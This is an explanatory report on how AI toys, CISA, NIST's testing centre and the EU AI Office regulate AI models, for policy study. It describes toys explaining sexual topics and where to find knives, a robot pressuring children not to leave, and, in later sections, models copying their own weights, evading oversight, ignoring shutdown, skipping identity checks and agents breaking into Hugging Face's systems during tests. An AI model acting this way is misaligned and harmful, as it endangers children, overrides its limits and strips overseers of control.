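The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 could allow the government to go further. It lets ministers write new safety rules for physical products, including their software, but not for software sold by itself. Ministers could, for example, require makers to test a toy's chatbot before sale. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reported that J. Paul Wright of the campaign group Alliance 4 Children complained in December 2026 that the UK government had the power to act on AI toys but had not used it.

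### What the toy tests found

Most of the public evidence about AI toys comes from consumer groups. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys on behalf of the US PIRG Education Fund, which has published a toy safety report every year for four decades. One toy could not stay online. The researchers asked the other three about dangerous objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They also tested how the toys responded when someone tried to say goodbye.

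In short exchanges, the toys mostly avoided questions about sex and drugs. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. In a longer exchange, when a researcher raised one sexual topic, the bear described it in detail and then brought up others, including role play between teachers and students. It also told researchers where to find knives, pills and matches.

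Curio's toy rocket, Grok, generally kept to its safeguards even in long conversations. The Miko 3 robot retained almost nothing between prompts, which made its conversation dull but also meant that its safeguards were unlikely to weaken over time. However, Miko discouraged users from leaving. When a researcher said he wanted to play with his friends, it started a nursery rhyme video, and at other times it said it would be sad if the user left.

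The testers were adults, some of them persistent, and Murray and colleagues acknowledged that a child was unlikely to ask about sex in the same way. The toys also gave different answers to the same question. The tests therefore show what the toys could say, but not how often a child would hear it. In early 2026 Common Sense Media, another nonprofit, reported that more than a quarter of the toys' outputs in its own tests included inappropriate content, according to KTVU's *Experts warn against AI toys for kids*. Such a figure depends heavily on the questions asked.

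OpenAI, which supplied Kumma's model, reacted faster than any regulator. It suspended FoloToy for violating its policies (Bacon, 2025, *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe*). FoloToy's chief executive told CNN on 19 November 2025 that the company had withdrawn its AI toys. Nine days later, the company announced that Kumma was back after what it called a rigorous review.

The repair seems to have worked. When PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in long chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Another toymaker, Alilo, told NBC News in December 2025 that it was conducting a review after PIRG's tests that year, but its plastic bunny gave sexually explicit answers again in 2026. The GoLabs AI Panda also gave sexually explicit answers and listed ten places to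 find knives.

R.J. Cross of PIRG told KERO that the bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40 (*AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*). The panda could resume a conversation a month later, and switching it off and on did not restore its safeguards. A younger child could therefore continue an older brother's conversation with the safeguards still weakened. A laboratory that tested each new panda for ten minutes would probably pass it because its safeguards would not yet have weakened.

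Retailers then did much of what a safety regulator might have done. Walmart and Macy's pulled two of the tested toys, according to CBS News' *Some AI toys may not be safe for kids*. Giella reported that by early December Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands and said that sellers of AI toys needed its approval in advance. Amazon removed Miko products even though PIRG had praised the Miko 3's improvements. It has not publicly explained how it will decide which toys to approve.

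State legislators have gone further. California's four-year ban on making and selling certain chatbot toys for children under 16 starts on 1 January 2027. New York's five-year ban, on toys intended for children 12 and under, starts on 22 February.

### Who could act on one toy

Suppose a company sells the same talking bear in the United States, Germany and the UK. The table shows which authorities could act on three problems.

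| Problem | United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery overheats | CPSC | National authority for toys | OPSS or local trading standards officers |
| Recorded conversations leak | FTC | Data protection authority; authority for radio equipment | Information Commissioner; OPSS only if the bear breaks the PSTI rules |
| The bear has a harmful conversation | FTC, if the company misled parents or acted unfairly; state authorities | National authority for toys or general product safety | OPSS or trading standards, but the legal basis is uncertain |

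The battery is the easy case because in all three places the authority can test a sample, show that it gets too hot and seek a recall. In the United States the recall would probably be voluntary, since the CPSC normally has to go through a formal hearing to order one.

In 2026, an AI toymaker left thousands of children's recorded conversations in an unsecured database, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Parents warned to avoid risky AI toys* (2026). Data protection authorities can fine a company for this. Since August 2025, EU radio equipment law has also required connected toys to protect personal data, so product authorities can take toys that leak data off the market. The Cyber Resilience Act will take over much of this role in December 2027. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur had already banned the talking doll My Friend Cayla in 2017 as a concealed listening device.

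Harmful conversations with AI toys are the hardest case in the United States. The FTC could check whether a company keeps its promises, such as the claim in Curio's app that its toys "don't discuss adult themes, violence, politics or other sensitive subjects". But FoloToy made no comparable promise about Kumma, the bear that did worst in 2025, so the FTC has less to check, although selling such a bear for children might itself mislead parents.

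### Whether psychological harm is a product hazard

The best argument for treating psychological harm as a product hazard is that regulators already do something similar. The CPSC limits lead in toys to 100 parts per million, partly because lead can damage children's learning and behaviour. The limit applies before any child is hurt, and parents may not notice the harm for years. If a toy's design damaged a child's development through conversation, it would be odd for the regulator to ignore the harm because no chemical was involved. The statute also refers to "illness" without limiting it to physical illness.

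A laboratory, however, can measure lead content and the length of a cord. According to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*, companies recalled, or the government warned about, nearly 500,000 pull-string toys in a year, some with strings longer than the standard allows. There is no comparable limit for emotional attachment, and no long-term studies show what AI companions do to children. An agency that judged conversations would also have to decide what children may hear about religion or death, subjects on which parents disagree. In the United States, it would soon face a free speech challenge. Feldman's worry about exceeding his authority is reasonable.

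That objection applies more strongly to judging a toy's opinions than to testing its design. A regulator could check whether a toy's safeguards still work after an hour of conversation, whether a restart clears its memory, and whether it discourages a child from leaving. None of these tests requires a view on whether God exists. They would not measure long-term harm, but they would have caught much of what PIRG found.

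The same tests could apply to a chatbot on a phone or tablet, which can hold the same conversation as a toy bear. It makes little sense to protect a child from a model only when it is inside a toy. Murray and colleagues cite the lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after consulting ChatGPT. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled that a mother could pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over the design of its app.

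Safety regulators' powers are poorly suited to stand-alone chatbots. A chatbot is probably not an "article" under the American statute, and whether it is an "item" under the EU's general regulation is debatable. Its provider may also change it every week. Because adults use general-purpose chatbots for work unrelated to children, blocking one could disrupt schools and businesses in a way that removing a toy bear from sale would not. An order to change a particular feature would be more sensible than a recall, but the regulator would need access to the system and enough expertise to check the change.

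EU compensation law now goes further than EU safety law on consumer AI. Under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product and people can claim compensation for medically recognised psychological harm. A family could therefore win damages over a defective chatbot that no product-safety authority had clear power to take off the market.

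## CISA and the Department of Homeland Security in United States AI oversight

American product regulators have little clear authority over AI models sold purely as software. Federal security agencies, including CISA, the cybersecurity agency in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), do part of the government's work on such models. CISA's role in AI grew under President Biden, shrank in 2025 and grew again in 2026. Throughout, CISA could give orders to federal civilian agencies but could not make an AI developer change a model or delay a release.

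### The first expansion, 2023 to 2024

Most of DHS's early AI work came from Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order dealt with privacy, discrimination and disruption to jobs as well as security, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, a summary in AGORA's database of AI policies.

Biden told DHS to gather assessments of how AI might endanger each critical infrastructure sector, such as energy or water. The department then had to turn NIST's voluntary AI risk management framework into guidelines for the companies that run this infrastructure. It also had to test AI tools that find flaws in government software, study whether AI could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, and set up an advisory board.

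The order gave its main power over AI developers to the Commerce Department instead. It required companies that trained the largest models to tell Commerce about their safety tests, under a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

CISA published its AI roadmap two weeks after the order. It planned to use AI in its work, help developers make AI systems secure by design, and protect critical infrastructure from people who use AI maliciously. It also planned to work with other agencies and countries and to hire and train staff who understood AI.

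The guidelines DHS issued for infrastructure companies in April 2024 covered attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or use of AI. Suppose a water utility uses AI to set its chlorine dose. A criminal might use a chatbot to write a convincing email to a technician, or tamper with the readings the AI relies on. The AI might also choose a dangerous dose after a flood because its training data contained no floods. DHS wanted utilities to prepare for that failure too, even though it involves no attacker.

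DHS announced the 22 members of its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board the same month. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company, along with academics, civil rights leaders, a governor and a mayor. The board could only advise. It gave DHS direct access to the heads of the leading AI companies, but those companies also helped write the advice addressed to them.

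The board's main product was a framework of roles for AI in critical infrastructure, which DHS published in November 2024. It divided responsibility among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. For example, if an electricity company used AI to forecast demand, the cloud provider would secure the data centre and watch for suspicious activity. The developer would test the model for dangerous capabilities and check that it behaved in line with human values. The electricity company would monitor its performance and tell customers how it used AI.

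The framework asked developers to do more about misaligned models than most cybersecurity guidance of the time did. But it was voluntary, and DHS published it nine days after Donald Trump won the presidential election.

### Revocation and cuts in 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the reports to Commerce. The same day, DHS's acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees. This disbanded the AI board and the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies.

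CISA kept its power to issue binding directives because that power comes from Congress, but its staff shrank. Federal News Network reported in June 2026 that the agency had gone from roughly 3,400 employees to 2,200 under Trump. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, put the loss since January 2025 at roughly 1,000. The White House had also asked Congress to cut CISA's 2026 budget by $491 million, accusing the agency of being more interested in censorship than in protecting critical systems, a reference to its earlier work on election disinformation.

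The administration still wanted DHS to do some work on AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which DHS would lead with help from NIST's testing centre and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Banking, electricity and other industries already have such centres, through which members warn one another about threats. An AI centre could work across industries, so that a hospital that discovered someone had poisoned a model it used, for instance, could warn a bank that used the same one. The plan also called for DHS to keep issuing guidance on AI-specific vulnerabilities, but its proposals were recommendations and gave the department no new legal powers.

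### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) called it a "marked change from his largely hands-off approach". Officials had become worried about how well the newest models could hack. They often cited Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software.

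The order's most discussed part is a voluntary arrangement for government access to models before release. The NSA and CISA develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*. The government uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers give the government early access to these models, then release them to "trusted partners", who use them to protect critical infrastructure. Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

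The government gets "up to 30 days" with a model before the trusted partners do, so a developer that offered only a week would still comply. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials other agencies must consult.

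Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to several banks on 1 October and lets the government test it from 1 September. The tests show that the model can break into a common type of router. Officials could warn the router's maker and ask the developer to wait for a patch, but the developer could refuse and release the model on schedule, because the order explicitly creates no licensing or preclearance system.

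CISA's other tasks are closer to its traditional work. Within 30 days it had to issue directives or guidance to speed up the defence of federal civilian systems. It also had to expand programmes that use AI for defence and help organisations such as state and local governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Small organisations like these run systems that attackers want to reach, but they can rarely afford the best defences.

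Trump put the Treasury, not CISA, in charge of a new AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the clearinghouse will work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and confirm software flaws, decide which to fix first and coordinate the release of patches. This work closely resembles the vulnerability coordination CISA already does and overlaps with the information-sharing centre in the 2025 plan. CISA helps run the clearinghouse, but a company that uses AI to find a flaw could reasonably be unsure which department to contact.

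The order is tougher on criminals than on developers. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases under existing law against people who use AI to break into computers or who use AI agents to unlawfully obtain data for use in a crime.

The day after the signing, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, divided AI security into three areas: securing advanced models, using AI for defence, and helping organisations understand the governance and data risks of adopting AI. He said CISA would "have a foot in every single one of those broad buckets", MeriTalk reported. Some work on misaligned models could fit within these areas, but he didn't mention it.

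### A directive about patches

CISA issued its first directive under the order, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, eight days later. It told agencies to fix high-risk software flaws quickly and to defer work on lower-risk ones (CISA, 2026). Federal News Network had expected it to tell them how to secure large language models instead.

The directive harmonises two older ones. The first, from 2019, gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-connected systems and 30 days to fix flaws one level less severe. The second, from 2021, set deadlines for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Severity scores do not measure the likelihood of an attack, so an agency could spend a week fixing a severe flaw in a system nobody could reach before addressing a less severe one that left its payroll exposed.

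AI makes this choice more urgent because it helps people find more flaws, which gives agencies more to fix. It also helps attackers compare a program before and after a patch, which can show them how to attack anyone who has not installed the patch. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reported that CISA cited both the volume of flaws and the shorter time to fix them.

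The directive determines how urgently federal agencies must fix dangerous software flaws, and has little to do with an AI system's goals or learned behavior. Suppose an agency uses an AI agent to process benefit claims. The directive would apply to a dangerous flaw in the software that runs the agent. But if the agent has learned to skip identity checks because this clears claims faster, there may be no flaw in the ordinary sense and no patch to install.

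CISA's directives bind only federal civilian agencies, as Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told AFCEA, an association for military and government technology specialists. But CISA could use them to put indirect pressure on an AI developer. In 2017, the year before CISA was created, DHS ordered agencies to remove Kaspersky products, and CISA could probably order them to remove an AI agent that endangered their systems. The law on directives covers information security risks as well as threats, so CISA would not necessarily have to show that anyone had attacked the agent. The developer could keep selling the agent to others, but it would lose government customers and perhaps some private ones who follow CISA's advice.

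CISA also has a few narrow powers over private companies. For example, since 2021 it has been able to subpoena internet providers to find out who owns a vulnerable system connected to critical infrastructure. CISA can then warn the owner but cannot order a repair.

### The strategy to 2030

In October 2026, CISA published *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*, a ten-page strategy for the rest of the decade. The three verbs stand for national cyber defence, infrastructure security and emergency recovery. According to ExecutiveGov, which covers government contracting, CISA will start to review its services against the strategy within 60 days, present an implementation plan within 180 days and report on progress within a year. The plan is therefore due around April 2027.

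AI appears in the strategy mostly as a useful technology and a weapon. CISA intends to lead the assessment and deployment of technologies such as AI that can improve critical infrastructure, and to work with operators against cyber threats. According to ExecutiveGov, Andersen's introduction described a move to an "aggressive, anticipatory stance" that removes adversaries' footholds before they can use them. This makes sense against a foreign hacker hiding in a power company's network, but is less helpful with an AI agent that the company installed itself.

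CISA took a similar view of AI in an alert on 30 November. It had responded to many incidents in which attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", tools that use language models to automate parts of an attack. According to MeriTalk, CISA found that these tools let attackers work faster and against more targets but did not change their methods. It advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet, limit permissions, keep logs on a separate protected system and watch for disabled security tools. The same precautions would help against a misaligned agent, but every AI agent in the alert was working for a human attacker.

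### The House bills of November 2026

House Republicans introduced four bills in November 2026 that would expand CISA's work on AI, according to ExecutiveGov. None would let CISA give orders to AI developers.

| Bill | Sponsor | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI INSIGHT Act | Matt Van Epps | Set rules for securing AI agents on federal civilian systems, with CISA's help |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | Morgan Luttrell | Create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including some that involve AI |
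| SECURE IT Act | Andy Ogles | Write into law DHS's existing role as the lead federal agency for the IT sector |
| BRIDGE AI Act | Vince Fong | Let CISA try out a programme to bring in AI specialists from laboratories, universities and companies |

All four bills had only been introduced. Each would need to pass the House and the Senate and be signed by the president before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters would have to reintroduce any bill that had not become law by then.

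The AI INSIGHT Act would do the most about AI systems themselves. Van Epps said agencies would be able to see which agents are on their networks, limit each one's access to what its job requires, watch what it does and shut it off if necessary. He presented agents as "a new potential target for adversaries", but an agency could use the same controls on the agent that skips identity checks, whether or not an adversary was involved. This may be the easiest way to extend CISA's work to misalignment, because no one would have to agree on what the agent intended.

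The ROOT CAUSE Act, co-sponsored by Democrat Ritchie Torres, would partly restore what DHS lost when it disbanded the Cyber Safety Review Board. Congress would set up the new board, making it harder for a future secretary to abolish. The board would look for causes and recommend changes, but could not regulate, enforce rules or assign civil or criminal liability. A majority of its members would have to approve each investigation.

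The SECURE IT Act would make CISA's position as the IT sector's main federal partner more secure. This might also affect AI companies, since many of them arguably belong to that sector. However, the Commerce Department is already an official partner of these companies.

### NIST's testing centre and its three names

That partner is NIST's centre for testing advanced AI models. It began in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The centre still used that name when it assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June 2026. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and federal agencies now use it for AI of any ability.

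The centre's work changed little when it was last renamed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* and an earlier Commerce Department description list several of the same tasks in almost the same words, including looking for backdoors in foreign AI systems. CAISSI remains the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for national security risks.

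CAISI concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list does not include loss of control, but the centre has written about AI agents that cheat in evaluations and published advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. It therefore has some of the expertise on misbehaving models that CISA lacks.

The division between classified and unclassified work could be awkward for a developer. CAISSI might test a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses under a voluntary agreement, while the NSA and CISA use their classified process to assess its hacking ability. Both tests could require access to the model in the busy weeks before a release. CAISSI is supposed to coordinate its methods with DHS and the intelligence agencies, which should reduce duplication.

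### Who can compel whom

The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center advises on protecting AI from foreign threats, mainly for national security systems and defence companies. The NSA opened it in 2023 as the AI Security Center. The center can't give orders, but the NSA's director can issue directives to agencies that run national security systems, much as CISA can to civilian agencies.

In October 2026 Trump added a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It coordinates federal work on AI and had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The report should appear around the start of February 2027. Clayton has experience in financial regulation and cybersecurity law but, as Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) noted, no background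 in the technology industry. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

| Body | Main work on AI | Can it compel anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Protects federal civilian networks; gives infrastructure operators warnings and tools | Federal civilian agencies, but not AI developers |
| CAISSI | Tests models and helps develop voluntary standards | No |
| NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Advises on protecting AI from foreign threats | No, but the NSA's director can direct agencies that run national security systems |
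| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal AI policy and reports to the president | No company; agencies only if the president orders them to cooperate |
| Justice Department | Investigates and prosecutes unlawful uses of AI | Anyone who has broken an existing law, through the courts |

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it coordinates the department's AI cases and is the main contact for Clayton's group. It can act against companies as well as individuals, but its stated purpose is to prevent misuse of AI, and there may be no crime when a model misbehaves without anyone intending it.

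The closest thing to federal oversight of misalignment is a voluntary accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed at the White House in September. Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December the administration and the companies set the end of the year as the deadline for each company to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to announce a process for controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", so that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Each company chooses its own auditor, and nothing in the accord lets CISA or CAISSI order a company to fix what the auditor finds.

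### Whether CISA should do more

Supporters of a larger role for CISA argue that it already works with the organisations that need help. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, pointed out that AI lets smaller groups attack "soft targets" such as local governments, which can't defend themselves against a foreign state. CISA has ten regional offices whose advisers know many of these organisations. If CAISI discovers that a new model can take over a type of water pump, CISA is better placed than CAISI to find out which towns use the pump and help them protect it.

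The Republican congressman Don Bacon also wants to expand CISA. He said the administration had weakened the agency because it did not realise how much CISA contributes to cyber defence. His support matters because his party controls both the House and the White House, and the White House proposed the cuts.

The most immediate objection is that CISA has too few staff. The June order has it helping to lead five initiatives with about a third fewer staff than it once had. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, told Congress that CISA needs 2,800 employees, but reaching that number would restore only about half the staff it lost. New staff would also need to understand how models learn, and AI companies pay people with that knowledge far more than the government does. If Congress gave CISA more AI work without more money, the agency might have to take people off the patching and incident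 response it already does well.

Trust is an argument for giving CISA a larger advisory role but against making it a regulator. A developer can tell CISA about a weakness in its model without expecting a fine, but might hesitate if CISA could block the model's release. The FDA's experience suggests that mandatory reporting can make this problem manageable, since medical device makers must report faults to it even though it can order recalls. AI developers, however, share their models with the government largely by choice, and can stop if they dislike how officials use the results. Voluntary access also depends on politics, as shown in January 2025, when DHS dismissed the AI board's members.

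CISA's focus on attackers is a more basic limit, but it's partly a choice. Federal policy on critical infrastructure has long covered accidents and natural disasters as well as attacks, and DHS included AI design failures in its 2024 guidelines. CISA could therefore help a water utility prepare for an AI system that sets the wrong chlorine dose, whatever the cause, by recommending a separate limit on the dose, a manual override and regular drills. To find out why the model chose that dose, CISA would probably need help from CAISI and the developer. If the developer refused to retrain the model, neither agency could force it to.

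## The EU AI Office's authority over general-purpose models

Unlike CISA and CAISI, the European Commission can make a developer fix an AI model. It acts through its AI Office, which also oversees how developers protect their models from theft. General-purpose models are therefore the main case in which one body is responsible for both safety and security.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

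Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the text of Article 55, which requires providers to evaluate these models, partly through simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks from their development, sale and use. Providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attackers.

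The article doesn't specify how to test a model or how many days a company has to report an incident. Most of that detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), a voluntary document that independent experts wrote for the Commission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

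OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The first published list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

Article 55 binds all these companies if they sell advanced models in the EU. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but following it is not conclusive proof. Article 55 requires a company that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

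### What a provider has to measure

Signatories must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes they list include misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals, none of which requires an attacker.

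Suppose a company trains a coding model. It has to write scenarios in which people could lose control of the model, then estimate how likely and how harmful each one is. It also has to define measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached. For example, the model might reach a tier if it copied itself to an outside server, without help, in one test out of ten.

The tiers must be based on capabilities, such as whether the model can evade oversight or recognise a test. The company may also include propensities, meaning what the model tends to do, but doesn't have to. This is defensible because a model's usual tendencies are hard to measure if it behaves differently during tests. But misalignment is a propensity, so the company could set all its tiers without measuring it, even though it has to consider misalignment when identifying risks.

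Before release, the company normally needs independent evaluators as well as its own testers. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before continuing to develop, sell or use the model. The company decides what is acceptable, but it must justify that decision to the AI Office.

### Safety duties and security duties

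The Code has separate commitments for safety and security, and the security commitment is much more specific.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep systemic risks from the model acceptable | Prevent theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release |
| Choice of measures | The company chooses; examples include filtering training data, monitoring outputs and releasing the model in stages | The company follows a detailed list or achieves the same objectives another way; it must, for instance, encrypt the weights and register every copy |
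| Main threats | Harmful behaviour; users who try to bypass safeguards | Outside hackers; insiders, including the model itself |
| Exemption | None for weaker models | Models less capable than one that anybody can download |
| Duration | The model's entire lifecycle | Until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them |

The difference probably reflects how much engineers know about each problem. They have encrypted files for decades, and an inspector can check whether a company encrypts its model weights. Nobody has an equally reliable procedure for giving a model the right aims.

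The security measures must at least protect against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A foreign intelligence service could spend far more, so a company that expects one to attack needs stronger protections.

The exemption for weaker models makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one, but it makes less sense for a model that might escape on its own. Sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test models, are on the security list, so any duty for an exempt company to use them would have to come from its safety commitment, which doesn't specifically require them.

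### A model that copies its own weights

Under the Code, a model that copies its weights out of secure storage causes a security breach, but the same behaviour also belongs in the company's assessment of loss of control. Samwald and colleagues use the term "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" for copying by either the model or a thief. They count AI models as possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies, but they also list self-replication as a cause of loss of control.

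If a company's coding model copied itself to an outside server, the company would have to explain the incident to the AI Office. Its security staff would account for how the model got past their controls, and its researchers for why the model tried to copy itself.

Sabotage by a model gets less attention. The Code includes it among insider threats, but the only measure it lists against sabotage is checking training data for tampering. That could catch an employee who had poisoned the data, but it would do little to stop a model that quietly weakened the company's safety software.

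The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or copied weights | Within 5 days |
| Death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Within 15 days |

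The time for reporting an incident starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days after that.

Loss of control is not on this list. If the coding model ignored shutdown commands for an hour but damaged nothing, the company would probably not have to file an incident report. It might have to update the general safety report on the model that it shares with the AI Office, but only within a "reasonable" time. Latham & Watkins also noted that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives companies some leeway.

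### The Commission's powers

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring that model into compliance.

According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can have a model withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Recalling a model that customers use online would mostly mean switching off access. A recall would be far less effective for a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

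The Digital Omnibus made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group. If OpenAI sells a recruitment assistant based on its own model, the AI Office supervises both the model and the assistant. If a German company builds the assistant on OpenAI's model, the AI Office supervises only the model, and the Bundesnetzagentur supervises the assistant. National authorities still supervise some systems, including those for critical infrastructure and regulated products, even when one company makes both the model and the system.

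The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records and question staff, but only in the EU, and the leading American laboratories do much of their work elsewhere. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the AI Office to act, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will, which is a long time if an AI agent is attacking other companies' computers.

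The AI Office also shares enforcement of the new ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent. The Office has a complaint tool for the systems in its remit, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent two sets of requests on 29 August. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

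On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She suspected that some of the industry's warnings about human extinction were marketing, but added that a company that considers its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

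By then, AI agents from both American companies had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, most prominently those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about these incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many there had been, which models were involved and which had happened in Europe.

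Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* had already called the earlier requests an investigation, but Virkkunen told journalists in November that requests for information come first and an investigation could follow.

### Tests and models inside the laboratory

The Act may not have applied to the incidents because they happened during tests. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before a company puts them on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach.

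According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relayed a Euronews report, experts thought the exclusion covered the incidents, but a Commission official thought the Act could apply once a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. Punto Informatico quoted an official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they became applicable after an escape like the one that affected Hugging Face.

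The Commission's aim is sensible, since an attack on a company's server does the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. But the Act's wording does not support it, because a model normally reaches the market when a company supplies it to others, and breaking into a server is not supply. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, not accidental escapes.

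The Commission has a better case if a version of the model was already on sale. Under the Code, a model can have many versions, and the duties cover its entire lifecycle. If a company released its coding model in May and lost control of an updated version during a test in July, it would struggle to argue that the test was unrelated to the product on the market.

It is harder to tell whether the AI Act covers a model that a company never sells. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model can count as being on the market if its provider builds it into a system that it puts into service. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so a coding assistant that a company builds from its own model and reserves for its engineers could fall under the Act. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but it does not apply to models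 with systemic risk.

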